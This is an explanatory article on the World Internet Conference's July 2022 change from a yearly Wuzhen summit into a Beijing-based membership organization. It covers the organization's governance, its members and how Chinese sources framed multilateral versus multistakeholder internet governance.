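# The World Internet Conference's Change into an International Organization in Beijing, July 2022

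## From a yearly conference in Wuzhen to an organization in Beijing

The World Internet Conference (WIC) is an international organization headquartered in Beijing. Its members are companies, industry associations, research institutes and individual experts. Its main event is the Wuzhen Summit, a yearly gathering of officials, executives and engineers in Wuzhen, a canal town in Zhejiang province in eastern China. The organization dates from 12 July 2022, but the gathering began in 2014 under the name World Internet Conference. Until 2022 that name referred only to the event, which the Chinese state organized. From the start the event has been part of a long dispute over who should make the rules of the internet.

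### Who makes the rules

Under multistakeholder governance, companies, engineers, civil society groups and governments all take part in making the rules. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the non-profit that coordinates the domain name system, works this way. So does the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly meeting where participants discuss internet policy but pass no binding rules. The UN Secretary-General convenes it under the Tunis Agenda, which governments agreed to in 2005. According to the IGF, its mandate was extended in 2015 for ten years, and it held its 17th meeting in Addis Ababa and online in 2022. The United Nations' *2024 World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit* (2024) lists governments, legislators, businesses, civil society and technical experts among those who attend.

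Under multilateral governance, governments set the rules, usually through bodies whose members are states. A company or campaign group can lobby its own government, but only the government can vote. China and Russia favour this model, as the Washington think tank Brookings noted in *Protecting the open internet from China's latest governance body*, a commentary on the WIC's founding.

China's preference goes together with a principle it calls cyber sovereignty, which holds that each state may govern the internet within its borders as it chooses. *Network Sovereignty* (2019), published on the World Internet Conference's website, defines it as "a natural extension of national sovereignty in cyberspace" and applies it to a country's network facilities, the activity on them and the information they carry. The principle supports the multilateral model because, if each part of the network falls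 under some state's authority, international rules are for states to settle among themselves. Critics see the principle mainly as a defence of censorship, since China blocks Facebook, Google and Twitter, among many other sites.

### The conference from 2014 to 2021

The first conference ran from 19 to 21 November 2014. HuffPost reported around 1,000 attendees and named the organizer as the State Internet Information Office, an earlier name for China's internet regulator, now the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). According to The China Project's *Global internet leaders kiss the ring in Wuzhen* (2017), the regulator's head, Lu Wei, was the chief organizer, and his guests included all the major Chinese technology tycoons and a handful of American executives. Brookings recorded that ICANN, Facebook and Cisco also took part. Outside the venue, the authorities detained seven people demonstrating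 for access to banned websites.

China's president, Xi Jinping, did not attend that year, and vice-premier Ma Kai read out his remarks. Xi called for a *duobian*, democratic and transparent international system of internet governance. *Duobian* is the ordinary Chinese word for "multilateral", and an English draft circulated at the conference has "multilateralism" in the same place. The China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and politics, translated the word as "multifaceted".

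Most people remember the first conference for the draft Wuzhen Declaration. At 11 pm on the night before the closing day, participants found it under their hotel-room doors, with a request to send any changes to the organizing committee before 8 am. Silicon Republic's *China slides internet declaration under conference attendees' hotel room doors* reported that many guests had already checked out. The Register's *Culture CLASH* (2014) printed the full text. Most of its nine points were uncontroversial, such as more broadband for developing countries, protection of minors, and cooperation against cybercrime. The contentious second point called for respect for the "Internet sovereignty of all countries" and for states not to abuse their "resource and technological strengths" to violate it.

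Accounts of what happened to the draft differ slightly. Brookings says few of those asked to sign it did, The Register reported that the conference never adopted it, and HuffPost reported that the closing speeches did not mention it. These accounts are broadly consistent if the organizers dropped the draft after seeing that most guests would not sign it.

Xi attended in person the next year. According to the Internet Governance Project, an academic research group, the organizers moved the second conference from late October to mid-December because he could not make the original date. The group called the event "unabashedly state-driven". Xi spoke for half an hour on 16 December 2015. "We should respect the rights of individual countries to govern their own cyberspace," he said, as quoted in AFP's *Every country should govern its own Internet* (2015), and he warned against "cyber hegemony".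 DW's *China defends national sovereignty in cyberspace* (2015) reported that he also wanted governments to cooperate in regulating the internet. In the same speech he proposed a "community with a shared future in cyberspace", his phrase for the international internet order China wants.

Few foreign leaders were in Xi's audience, according to Fortune's *China's Xi spreads censorship ideals at internet conference* (2015). Pakistan sent its president, and Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan sent their prime ministers. Business Insurance listed Facebook, Microsoft, IBM, LinkedIn and Netflix among the American companies attending. Ordinary Chinese users could not reach Facebook's site, but visitors to Wuzhen received special passes that let them bypass the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign sites.

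The conference also gained a standing advisory committee that week. Xu (2015) reported for Xinhua, China's state news agency, that it had 31 members from government, business, universities and the technical community. The co-chairs were Jack Ma, founder of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, and Fadi Chehadé, then still the president of ICANN. Chehadé's acceptance helped the organizers because it tied the head of a leading multistakeholder body to an event that critics saw as a campaign against that model.

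Human rights groups objected to the 2015 conference, but the American companies still attended. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, and GreatFire, which monitors Chinese censorship, called for a boycott. SC Media's *Non-profits call for boycott of Chinese summit* quoted GreatFire's co-founder, Charlie Smith, who described the guests as "complicit actors in the Chinese censorship regime". Later accounts have confused the groups' requests. Brookings wrote that Amnesty International had asked technology companies to boycott the conference, but Amnesty's statement, *Tech companies must reject China's repressive internet rules* (2015), contains no such request. Amnesty wanted the companies to "be prepared to say no to China's repressive internet regime", which they could have done while attending.

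At the third conference, in November 2016, Xi spoke by video and again promised to "uphold cyberspace sovereignty", the South China Morning Post reported in *Communist Party leadership calls for fairer global governance of internet*. The Internet Governance Project discussed one professor's argument that the 2016 meeting had taken a "multistakeholder turn". In his view, China had used the 2014 meeting to express anger at the Snowden leaks about American surveillance and the 2015 meeting to invoke cyber sovereignty in self-defence, but by 2016 the organizers were more interested in consensus.

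The conference drew its most prominent guests in December 2017, when Apple's Tim Cook and Google's Sundar Pichai headlined. A year later its appeal seemed to be fading, judging by the title of The Star's *China's grand internet vision is starting to ring hollow* (2018). But attendance held up, with the organizers counting about 1,500 participants in 2018 and slightly more in 2019, when delegates came from 83 countries and regions.

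The conference did not stop for two years during the pandemic, although Brookings wrote in 2022 that it was back "after a two-year hiatus". *China ready to work with other countries to build global cyberspace community* (Xue and Hu, 2020), a South China Morning Post article from Wuzhen, reports that Zhuang Rongwen, by then the CAC's director, opened the 2020 event on 23 November by reading a letter from Xi. China Daily's *Xi sends congratulatory letter to World Internet Conference* (2020) shows that the event lasted two days and had an altered name, World Internet Conference – Internet Development Forum.

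The CAC and the Zhejiang government hosted the 2021 Wuzhen Summit, which opened on 26 September (China Daily, *Xi sends congratulatory letter to World Internet Conference*, 2021). The organizers expected nearly 2,000 representatives from over 80 countries and regions to attend in person or online (Xinhua, *World Internet Conference to open in China's Wuzhen on Sept 26*, 2021).

The pandemic was only one reason the conference was quieter in these years. In *China's World Internet Conference goes 'international'*, Li also pointed to Chinese technology entrepreneurs, who were keeping a low profile while regulators put pressure on their companies.

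### 12 July 2022

The founding ceremony took place in Beijing on a Tuesday. The senior official there was Huang Kunming, a member of the Communist Party's Political Bureau and head of its Publicity Department. According to Science and Technology Daily's *World Internet Conference Organization Inaugurated* (2022), he read out a congratulatory letter from Xi and then gave a speech.

China Daily's *President welcomes founding of World Internet Conference as international body* (2022) lists three foreign and UN figures who spoke by video: Liu Zhenmin, the UN under-secretary-general for economic and social affairs; Nii Narku Quaynor, a Ghanaian engineer who helped bring the internet to Africa; and John Hoffman, chief executive of GSMA Ltd, part of the global trade association of mobile operators. China Daily (2022) adds Zhao Houlin, secretary-general of the International Telecommunication Union,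 the UN agency for telecommunications. None of these accounts names the person who presided.

According to the announcement, the WIC was now an international organization. Six bodies, including Alibaba, Tencent and GSMA, had initiated it, and about 100 organizations, companies and individuals from some 20 countries had joined. Zhuang would lead it while he remained director of the CAC. Li gave Zhuang's new title as director-general, though Zhuang has signed as chair. The organization planned to hold regional and thematic meetings through the year and keep the Wuzhen Summit as its annual meeting.

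The name "World Internet Conference" now referred to both the yearly summit in Wuzhen and the new organization in Beijing, so some early foreign accounts confused the two. The China Media Project wrote that China had announced the organization "amid the latest WIC in Zhejiang province", but the ceremony was in Beijing, four months before that year's Wuzhen Summit. Brookings similarly described the World Internet Conference as an event that "took place on July 12 in Beijing". The error matters a little because a founding during a summit would suggest that the delegates had some say in it.

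### Who asked for an organization

The WIC says it made the change because others wanted it. On its membership page, it wrote that in recent years the international community had "proposed to build the WIC into an international organization". Its general introduction, World Internet Conference (2022), credits "multiple stakeholders" with the idea of a membership system. Huang made a weaker claim at the ceremony. According to Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Inaugural Ceremony Held in Beijing* (2022), he described the founding as a response to a wide call for "dialogue, consultation and cooperation in cyberspace", which people could support without wanting a new organization in Beijing.

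Neither of the WIC's own texts names a proposer or gives a date. If foreigners did make the proposal, the advisory council is a likely place to find it, since it had foreign members and published its shared views. In the World Internet Conference's *Wuzhen Outlook 2018* (2018), the council called the conference an important platform for communication and hoped it would keep promoting exchange and cooperation. It also wanted better mechanisms of internet governance in general, but did not suggest that the conference should become one. In the World Internet Conference's *Wuzhen Outlook 2019* (2019), the council again asked for "more effective mechanisms", this time "under the framework of the United Nations". If this was a request for anything definite, it was for action at the UN.

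The last point of the 2014 draft declaration is an older and closer match. It proposed "a regular cooperation mechanism and communication platform of cyberspace". But this was the wish of whoever wrote the draft, which the international guests that year declined to adopt.

Someone may have made the proposal in private, or at the meetings of 2020 and 2021. GSMA's role as an initiator shows that at least one organization from outside China wanted the change by July 2022. The other five initiators are all Chinese, so on this evidence "the international community" overstates how much of the request came from outside China.

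### The first summit under the new organization

The 2022 Wuzhen Summit ran from 9 to 11 November (Zhuang, 2022, *New Year Greetings from World Internet Conference*). Xi sent another letter. Some 2,100 guests from over 120 countries and regions took part, a record according to Xinhua's *2022 World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit sees record participants* (2022). This figure includes people who attended online, so it is not directly comparable with the roughly 1,500 guests of 2018 and 2019, when the summit was held only in person. Xinhua also counted nine consecutive years of summits, so the official tally includes the two-day forum of 2020.

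Much of the programme was familiar from earlier conferences, including forums, a technology expo, a competition for internet businesses and a ceremony for "world leading" scientific and technological achievements, by then in its seventh year. The organizers received 257 entries for the ceremony and honoured 15. The new item was a symposium for the organization's members, which more than 30 of their representatives attended.

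## The charter, the governing bodies and the members

### The charter and the registration

A first meeting of members approved the WIC's charter (*zhangcheng* in Chinese) before the July ceremony, according to the World Internet Conference's *WIC welcomes first anniversary as an international organization* (2023). The founders also elected a president, a vice-president, a secretary-general and a Council. Members gathered in Wuzhen that November.

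Web searches in Chinese and English found no published copy of the charter and no registration record for the organization. The rules below therefore come from the WIC's descriptions of itself, which leave out much of what a charter would specify, such as who may vote, how members fill the Council's seats and who nominates the chair.

The World Internet Conference (WIC) wrote in its September 2022 introduction that its initiators had registered it under the laws and regulations of the People's Republic of China. In a WeChat post, which the Silk Road Chamber of International Commerce reproduced in *Chairman Lu Attend Member Representative Symposium of 2022 World Internet Conference*, the WIC called itself an "international, industrial and non-profit social organization". "Social organization" is the Chinese legal term for non-governmental bodies that register with the civil affairs authorities,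 and one with members would normally be a "social group" (*shehui tuanti*). The WIC later rewrote its introduction with newer membership figures and dropped the sentence on registration, but nothing in the new version suggests that its legal status changed.

If the WIC registered as a social group, Chinese rules for such groups would explain why the CAC, which had been behind the conference from the beginning, is not one of the six initiators. An undated registration guide on the website of Peking University Health Science Center advises against having state organs or public institutions with administrative functions as initiators of a social group, and bars both from membership. The CAC would therefore have been barred from joining the WIC, but bodies under it could have joined if they had no administrative powers of their own, as could its director as a private individual.

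More recent rules hint at what else registration may involve. In July 2026 the Ministry of Civil Affairs, the Ministry of Science and Technology and the China Association for Science and Technology issued guidelines for international science organizations that register in China. Wu (2026), in *New Rules for Registering International Science and Technology Organizations*, a report for the Beijing News, summarized them:

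- A supervising body has to approve the application before the ministry will register the organization.
- The leadership should include both Chinese and foreign nationals, but the legal representative and the full-time secretary-general must be Chinese.
- Foreigners should in principle make up at least a third of the members.

These guidelines were issued four years after the WIC's founding, so they did not govern it. They cover the natural sciences and engineering, although organizers in other fields may consult them. Still, the WIC's leadership fits the pattern, with a Chinese chair, a foreign vice-chair and a Chinese secretary-general. The WIC's introductions do not name a supervising body, but if the WIC also has one, the CAC is the obvious candidate.

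The mission on the WIC's website is the nearest public substitute for the charter's statement of purpose. The WIC's stated aims are to build a platform for "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", to address security challenges and to "build a community with a shared future in cyberspace". The last phrase is Xi's, so a foreign company that joins the WIC is joining a body that has his phrase among its aims. The more detailed list of tasks in the introduction is blander, covering digital infrastructure and poverty reduction, dialogue among "multi-stakeholders", cooperation on security, cultural exchange and the spread of technical standards.

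### The governing bodies

The General Assembly is the supreme decision-making body and meets once every five years. The members held their founding meeting in 2022, so the next assembly should be in 2027. Whoever controls the organization between assemblies therefore controls nearly everything it does. The long gap is not suspicious in itself, since the member states of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) hold their supreme conference only every four years.

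The Council and the Secretariat share the WIC's daily work, and the WIC's wording does not clearly separate their roles. The Council is "the executive body" and runs "the day-to-day work" between assemblies. The Secretariat is "the standing executive body" and carries out "various daily work". The Council probably makes the decisions, while the Secretariat, with its permanent staff, prepares them and carries them out. Foreign analysts disagree about who really directs the Secretariat. The China Media Project translated the Council's Chinese name, *lishihui*, as "board of directors".

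The Council certainly has the power to admit members. In early December 2024, the World Internet Conference (2024) announced that the first Council had adopted a list of new members at its sixth meeting, including the American chipmaker AMD. The Council had therefore met six times in under two and a half years. It was still called the "first Council", which suggests that its term runs from one General Assembly to the next.

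The WIC invites well-known figures to join its High-level Advisory Committee, which it describes as a think tank. The committee has no decision-making role. Xinhua (2015) described the job of its predecessor, the advisory committee of 2015, as advising on the conference and contributing ideas for the development of the internet in China. The new committee is supposed to advise on the WIC's development and on the internet worldwide.

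Specialized committees were part of the plan from the start. China Daily (2022) listed them with the other bodies in an editorial the day after the ceremony. According to the World Internet Conference, the first was a committee on artificial intelligence in 2024, although a working group on data had existed since 2023. A committee on digitizing cultural heritage followed in November 2025, and there is also one on e-commerce. A roster from the World Internet Conference (2025) lists Wei Kai, of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, and John Higgins, chairman of the Global Digital Foundation, as co-leads of one of the AI committee's programmes.

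The founding also changed who formally puts on the Wuzhen Summit. Legal Daily's *2026 World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit to Be Held from November 2 to 5* (2026) names the WIC as host and the provincial government as organizer, and the programme included a Council meeting. The CAC, which was still a host in 2021, is no longer listed, but its director chairs the WIC.

### The first officers

The founders elected Zhuang Rongwen, who had run the CAC since 2018, as chair. The WIC's anniversary account calls this post president and does not name the people elected, so their names come from other records.

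The secretary-general, Ren Xianliang, also came from the CAC. He was a deputy minister there when he briefed the press before the second conference in December 2015, as the Chinese Academy of Engineering's *Internet tycoons on World Internet Conference* (2021) shows. In November 2022 he moderated the members' symposium in Wuzhen, where Zhuang gave an address.

Francis Gurry, the vice-chair, is an Australian lawyer who led the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents, trademarks and copyright, until 2020. The World Internet Conference's *Individual Members* (2023) lists him as vice-chair in October 2023. He probably held the post from the start, because the first Council was still in office then. He was the only one of the three with long experience of running a UN agency, but men from the CAC held the chair and handled daily management.

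### The six initial members

The World Internet Conference (WIC) names its six initial members but does not say who controls them. Their ownership and chains of command are public record, and are relevant because the WIC presents the six as the founders.

The **China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC)** is the national registry. It runs the ".cn" domain, allocates IP addresses and surveys internet use, according to the World Economic Forum's *China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC)*. It began under the Chinese Academy of Sciences and has answered to the CAC since 2014.

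**CNCERT** is the national computer emergency response team, which monitors cyberattacks and coordinates the response to them. It describes itself as non-governmental, but a 2018 reorganization of party and state bodies moved its parent centre from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology to the CAC.

**Zhejiang Lab**, which the WIC sometimes spells "Zhijiang Lab", is a research institute in Hangzhou. The Zhejiang provincial government, which also organizes the Wuzhen Summit, founded it in 2017 with Zhejiang University and Alibaba.

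**Alibaba** is a private company with shares listed in New York and Hong Kong. A partnership of senior managers has the right to nominate most of its board. Alibaba is also involved in Zhejiang Lab, another initial member.

**Tencent**, the owner of the messaging service WeChat, is listed in Hong Kong. Its co-founder Ma Huateng runs it, and its largest shareholder is Prosus, a Dutch investment company. Neither Tencent nor Alibaba is state-owned, but both depend on the goodwill of Chinese regulators.

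GSMA, based in London, is the only initial member with headquarters outside China. Its member companies elect its board. China's three state-owned carriers, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, belong to GSMA, and by July 2025 all three were also WIC members. Their membership in GSMA gives it a strong commercial reason to accept an invitation from Beijing, but does not give China control of the organization.

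Two of the six founders reported to the man who became chair, and the province that hosts the summit created a third. The CAC could therefore have a large say in the founding without being a founder, though the initiative may also have had other sources.

### Who may join

The World Internet Conference sets out six categories of membership.

| Category | Who may apply |
|---|---|
| Initial members | Nobody new: the category consists of the six initiators |
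| Senior members | Organizations and institutions with significant influence in internet-related fields |
| Members | The same organizations and institutions |
| Individual members | Experts, industry figures, current or former leaders of important international organizations, and young people from the WIC's youth leadership programme |
| Cooperation members | Small and medium-sized companies at least two years old, from developing countries other than China |
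| Non-profit institution members | Non-profit institutions at least two years old and with some influence |

The WIC gives the same criteria for senior and ordinary members, so the difference probably lies in fees or privileges. The cooperation category excludes Chinese companies, so every firm it brings in makes the membership more international. Its most likely purpose is to recruit from the developing countries whose support China seeks in arguments over internet governance.

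None of the categories is for states. The *China Daily* editorial includes "authorities" among the sources of members, but this looks like a translation error. *Science and Technology Daily* mentioned only international organizations, enterprises, institutions, experts and scholars, and in November 2022 the World Internet Conference wrote of "authoritative industry organizations".

Politicians can still belong to organizations that are members. One of the non-profit members that the World Internet Conference (2024) introduced is the African Parliamentary Network on Internet Governance, a Tanzanian organization that brings together members of parliament from different African countries. It dates from 2022, so it had only just reached the minimum age for membership. Only the network itself is a member, and no parliament or government joined through it.

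The World Internet Conference promises its members entry to its events, priority for important meetings and specialized committees, research reports, training, and publicity through its media channels. It does not list a vote among these benefits, though members presumably have one in the General Assembly, since they approved the charter in 2022.

### Why the WIC is not an intergovernmental organization

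The WIC is very different from an intergovernmental organization such as the ITU. States created the ITU by treaty and are its full members. They elect its Council from among themselves, and China won another term in November 2026, as Xu Ke (2026) reported in *China Successfully Re-elected to the Council of the International Telecommunication Union*.

Companies and technical bodies can also join the ITU, but with a lesser status. ITU's *New Sector Members, Associates and Academia* lists CNNIC, China Mobile and the Russian security company Kaspersky Lab as Sector Members, a category that lets them take part in technical work. The ITU's working group on internet policy admits only member states and consults everyone else, according to ITU's *Council Working Group on international Internet-related public policy issues (CWG-Internet)*. CNNIC therefore participates in the ITU while the Chinese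 government votes there, whereas CNNIC is a founder of the WIC and the government is formally absent from it.

No government has signed a treaty to set up the WIC, so none has a duty to fund it or to carry out its decisions. Foreign governments also have no seat from which to amend its rules or vote out its chair. The WIC is a legal person under the law of one country, whose authorities could in principle dissolve it, whereas no single state could dissolve the ITU.

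Registration under national law does not make an organization a tool of the state. ICANN is a non-profit corporation under California law, and on paper the WIC is closer to ICANN than to the ITU. However, ICANN's published bylaws bar national government officials from serving as directors. The WIC's charter is not available for comparison, but it evidently contains no such bar, because a serving minister is the chair.

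The WIC's description of itself as an "international organization" is true in a loose sense that requires only an international membership, but English readers may take it to mean more. *Legal Daily* applied the same term to all three named supporters of the 2026 summit. Two of them, the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs and WIPO, belong to the UN system, while the third, GSMA, is a trade association.

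### The founding members and the list of 2023

The figures announced in July 2022, about 100 members from nearly 20 countries, are difficult to check. Li noted at the time that the WIC had not published a list of members. In November 2022 the WIC added to the confusion by calling everyone who had joined by then its "initial members", a term it otherwise uses only for the six initiators.

The World Internet Conference's *WIC Member Representative Symposium held in Wuzhen* (2022) lists some early corporate members among the speakers at that month's symposium. They include executives of the Chinese companies China Unicom, JD.com (an online retailer), NetEase and Sohu, and of the foreign companies Tesla, Qualcomm and Nokia. Kaspersky Lab sent the general manager of its China arm. These foreign firms all sell to Chinese customers. Membership gave them regular contact with the officials who regulate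 the market, which would be reason enough to join whatever they thought of China's views on internet governance.

The full list of individual members dates from October 2023, fifteen months after the founding, so it does not show who the first members were. It has 33 names, including the three officers. Sixteen are Chinese and 17 are foreign, counting the computer scientist Zhang Ya-Qin as Chinese. He is the only doubtful case, because the list describes him as a *foreign* academician of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Counting him as foreign gives 15 Chinese and 18 foreign members.

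Many of the Chinese members have held state posts or belong to the national academies. Jiang Xiaojuan is a former deputy secretary-general of the State Council, China's cabinet. Fang Binxing is listed as an academician and a chief scientist at China Electronics Corporation, but he is far better known as the "father of the Great Firewall" for his part in designing it. Fewer members come from business, including Shen Nanpeng of the investment firm Sequoia China and Zhang Yong, a former chief executive of Alibaba. Zhuang is the only serving government minister among the 33. He is a member as an individual, which allows him to chair the association even though the state organ he heads probably could not join it.

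The foreign members are mostly engineers, and many became known decades ago. Five are listed as fathers of the internet in a country or continent: Chon Kilnam in South Korea, Jun Murai in Japan, Louis Pouzin in France, Werner Zorn in Germany and Nii Quaynor in Africa. Three others work for Russian companies or institutions, including Eugene Kaspersky, head of Kaspersky Lab.

The near-even split makes the individual membership look much more international than the six initial members, five of whom are Chinese. But an individual's membership carries little institutional weight. A single person can also add a country to the total, as Quaynor could for Ghana or the engineer Mahabir Pun for Nepal. If most of these people joined at the founding, individuals may account for a good part of the "nearly 20 countries".

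Paul Wilson is the most significant foreign name after Gurry's. He was then director general of APNIC, the registry for IP addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. APNIC is part of the multistakeholder system that China's multilateral model would subordinate to governments. Like Chehadé in 2015, Wilson gave the WIC a link to the institutions that run the internet, but his membership was personal and did not commit APNIC to anything.

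## How Chinese officials and state media presented the change

Chinese officials presented the WIC as something China was giving to the world, especially to poorer countries. The official and state media statements differ in authority. Xi's letter and Huang's speech came from the leadership, and the State Council Information Office, the Chinese cabinet's press office, followed them with a white paper in November 2022. China Daily, an English-language newspaper owned by the Party's Publicity Department, ran an unsigned editorial. CGTN, the state television network for foreign audiences, published signed commentaries by academics, with a notice that the views were the writers' own.

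### The speeches of 12 July

Xi's letter was general. According to the official summary in China Daily (2022), he hoped the organization would contribute to the internet's development and governance. He wrote that "the future of cyberspace should be jointly built by all countries" and promised that China would help make it fairer, more open, safer and more vibrant. *Xi* (Mo, 2022), a newspaper report of the ceremony, adds that he wanted the WIC to encourage consultation through dialogue, and shared benefits through practical cooperation. He does not mention cyber sovereignty or the multilateral model in either account, though he had pressed both in Wuzhen in 2015. He probably left them out because the letter welcomed companies and engineers from some 20 countries, many of whom had no wish to take sides.

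Huang credited Xi more directly. According to Mo, he told the ceremony that the founding showed China taking responsibility for the prosperity and stability of cyberspace "under the guidance of Xi's vision". He also spoke of a wide international call for the organization, so he credited both Xi and the international community.

Speakers from outside China talked mostly about getting people online. Liu Zhenmin of the UN called the gap between developed and developing countries unacceptably wide and welcomed China's willingness to help close it. Quaynor wanted help with internet research infrastructure in Africa, and suggested that Africa and Asia work together to connect the remaining two billion people. John Hoffman of GSMA, who sat on the WIC's first Council, looked forward to more collaboration. In Mo's account, none of the three endorsed China's views on who should govern the internet.

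China Daily quotes Zhao Houlin, the ITU's secretary-general, as hoping to "advance digital cooperation among multi-stakeholders in cyberspace". The term "multi-stakeholder" is normally associated with the model of internet governance that China opposes, which Zhao was unlikely to promote. In *Diplomacy is the Point of China's World Internet Conference* (2015), Fang, a former journalist at Guangzhou's Southern Weekly, had predicted that Zhao would do his utmost to promote multilateral governance at the ITU, because he owed his election largely to the Chinese government. If Fang judged him correctly, Zhao saw no conflict between "multi-stakeholder" and "multilateral".

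### The editorial

China Daily made the fullest argument of that week in *New platform to promote fairer, more wholesome cyberspace* (2022), published the day after the ceremony. It noted that 2.9 billion people, most of them in less-developed countries, had no internet access, and argued that this digital divide widens the gap in development and helps pass poverty from one generation to the next. It accused big technology companies of using trade negotiations to "lock in binding international rules" that protect their monopolies and stop governments from regulating them. It concluded that all countries together, "not one single country", should agree the rules of cyberspace.

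Governments were negotiating rules for electronic commerce at the World Trade Organization, in talks that China had joined in 2019 along with the United States and the European Union. A trade agreement limits what later governments can do. A country where most people are still offline cannot easily foresee what it will want to regulate in ten years, and it has good reason to want a say before others set the rules.

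The editorial makes a much weaker case that the WIC would help solve this problem. It argues that technology companies have too much influence over the rules and governments too little, yet the WIC admits technology companies but not governments. The WIC also has no power over trade agreements. At most it could give officials from poorer countries a place to exchange information, which the Wuzhen Summit already did.

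China Daily also called its view of the rules "the common view" of the WIC's members, but the wording suggests that the newspaper took it from a speech Xi gave at Wuzhen more than six years before they joined. In the official English text, *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China* (Xi, 2015), Xi rejected the mentality of "zero-sum game or 'winner takes all'" and wanted dialogue based on mutual respect and trust, leading to a "multilateral, democratic and transparent" system of internet governance. The editorial repeats all of this almost word for word, though some members may well agree with it.

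### The charge of cyber hegemony

China Daily did not name the "one single country". Xin Ge (2022), in *Cyberspace to impact mankind's shared future*, did. Ge, an associate professor at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, listed three problems of internet governance in this commentary for CGTN:

- **Harmful content.** Ge's examples include rumours, spam and "misinterpreting government policies". The commentary praises a CAC campaign that removed more than 22 million items in 2021.
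- **Hacking.** Ge cites a report of March 2022 by the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, which found that hackers with US government backing had attacked China for over a decade.
- **Cyber hegemony.** In Ge's account, the United States built the network, then managed it and then controlled it, in order to make the rules. It has militarized cyberspace since 2010, and with its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance it runs surveillance on 134 countries.

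The Snowden leaks give solid support to the complaint about surveillance. The hacking charge relies on one Chinese company's report. The claim of control is out of date for the domain name system, because the US government gave up its formal supervision of ICANN's work on that system in 2016. On harmful content, many foreign readers would not accept that anyone should police misreadings of a government's policies. Ge also does not explain how a membership organization in Beijing would restrain American intelligence agencies.

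Fang had argued in 2015 that China's preferred model would make surveillance worse. He wrote that companies, campaigners and other governments could have resisted the US National Security Agency under a genuine multistakeholder system, but that outsiders would have had no right to object under a multilateral one. The first claim is too hopeful, since no multistakeholder body has authority over an intelligence agency. The second is harder to rebut, because if each state governs its own part of the internet without interference, foreigners have little standing to complain about what it does there.

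The Chinese government also made the charge of hegemony. On 7 November 2022, two days before the Wuzhen Summit opened, the State Council Information Office published the white paper *Jointly Build a Community with a Shared Future in Cyberspace*, which describes "cyber-hegemonism" as a new threat to world peace and development. In that passage the government blamed only "certain countries", but later in the paper it accused the US government by name of continuing cyber attacks and cyber theft.

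The white paper also contains a more precise version of the complaint about a single country. The government wanted a guarantee that no country's top-level domain, such as ".cn", would be at risk because the institutions running the internet's core systems were under another country's jurisdiction. The demand is reasonable while ICANN is a Californian corporation, but it is an argument for changing ICANN's legal position, and the WIC has no role in that.

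The government called the United Nations the "main channel" for governing cyberspace and described China as "fully engaged" in the IGF. It did not present the WIC as a rival to existing bodies. The white paper's chapter on China's contributions has a short passage on the WIC, in which the government credits the Wuzhen conferences with turning "China's experience, ideas, and wisdom" into practice and explains the organization's founding as a response to "calls to upgrade" the conference. The Chinese text attributes the proposal to "international parties", again without naming them.

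The World Internet Conference (WIC) presents itself differently to foreign members, as a platform that started in China but "belongs to the internet community of the world". China Daily's *Internet family gathers for global summit* (2022) used nearly the same wording. In the white paper, however, the government counted the WIC among its own means of spreading Chinese ideas about the internet, a description that members might not share.

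### "Multilateral" and "multi-stakeholder"

China Daily called the organization's founding "a victory for multilateralism in cyberspace" in an editorial. The World Internet Conference's website lists facilitating dialogue on internet governance "among multi-stakeholders" as one of its missions. In debates about the internet, "multilateral" and "multi-stakeholder" usually refer to opposite models.

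Fang explains that the term "multi-stakeholder" commits a speaker to treating everyone involved as equals, while "multilateral" lets others take part under government leadership.

Chinese diplomats have fought over the difference. According to Fang, China pushed for the word "multilateral" at NetMundial, a conference on internet governance that Brazil hosted in 2014, and refused to sign the outcome because it left the word out. In December 2015, after six months of negotiation, China, Russia and their allies got the word into the UN's ten-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society. Given this history, a state newspaper probably used the word deliberately.

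Still, the two ideas can appear together, as they do in the Tunis Agenda of 2005. In it, governments agreed that the management of the internet should be "multilateral, transparent and democratic", with the full involvement of business and civil society. Xi's formula is therefore close to one that Western governments had also accepted. The agenda does not specify what full involvement means when the parties disagree, and the two camps have argued about this since.

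The WIC refers to "multi-stakeholders" without saying whether they should help make decisions. In its mission text they hold dialogues, and in Zhao's speech they cooperate. In a statement from a 2024 forum, the WIC called for deeper "multilateral and multi-stakeholder exchanges". A supporter of the multilateral model can therefore agree with all of these statements.

### How Chinese sources combine the two

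Chinese officials usually join the two ideas with a third term, "multi-party participation" (*duofang canyu*). In 2015 Xi called for "a multilateral approach with multi-party participation", and the white paper repeats the pair. The usual Chinese term for "multi-stakeholder", *duo liyi xiangguanfang*, occurs in the Chinese text only in the name of an IGF advisory group. "Multi-party" is the weaker term because it commits the speaker to letting others take part but not to treating them as equals.

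In the white paper's proposals for a fairer system of governance, the Chinese text has both "multilateral" and "multi-party" participation, while the English translation has only "multilateral". This is evidence against the idea that officials add the second half of the formula to please foreigners.

Lang Ping, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, offered a gentler reading in *China's internet diplomacy after the Wuzhen summit*, a commentary for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. Lang wrote that *duobian*, the word for "multilateral", can cover companies and other non-state actors as well as states. In Lang's view, the two models are therefore opposite ends of one spectrum, and it makes more sense to deal with specific issues than to impose one model on all of them. That advice is sensible, since governments could hardly attend to every technical question. But the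 reading of *duobian* does not fit Xi's speech, because he would not have needed to add "multi-party" if the word already covered everyone.

The most detailed attempt to reconcile the two predates the organization. In 2019, the conference's organizing committee published *Jointly Build a Community with a Shared Future in Cyberspace*, a concept document whose title the government reused for its white paper. It called for an approach that was both "multilateral and multi-party", and gave each participant a role.

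| Participant | Role in the 2019 document |
|---|---|
| Governments | A "critical and leading role": they make national law and help write international rules |
| The UN and other intergovernmental organizations | Develop international rules |
| Non-governmental international organizations | Coordinate with the intergovernmental ones |
| Internet companies | Obey the law, explore best practices and cooperate |
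| Technical communities | Help develop standards and give technical guidance |
| Social organizations | Make suggestions and proposals |
| Individual citizens | Obey the law and regulate their own behaviour online |

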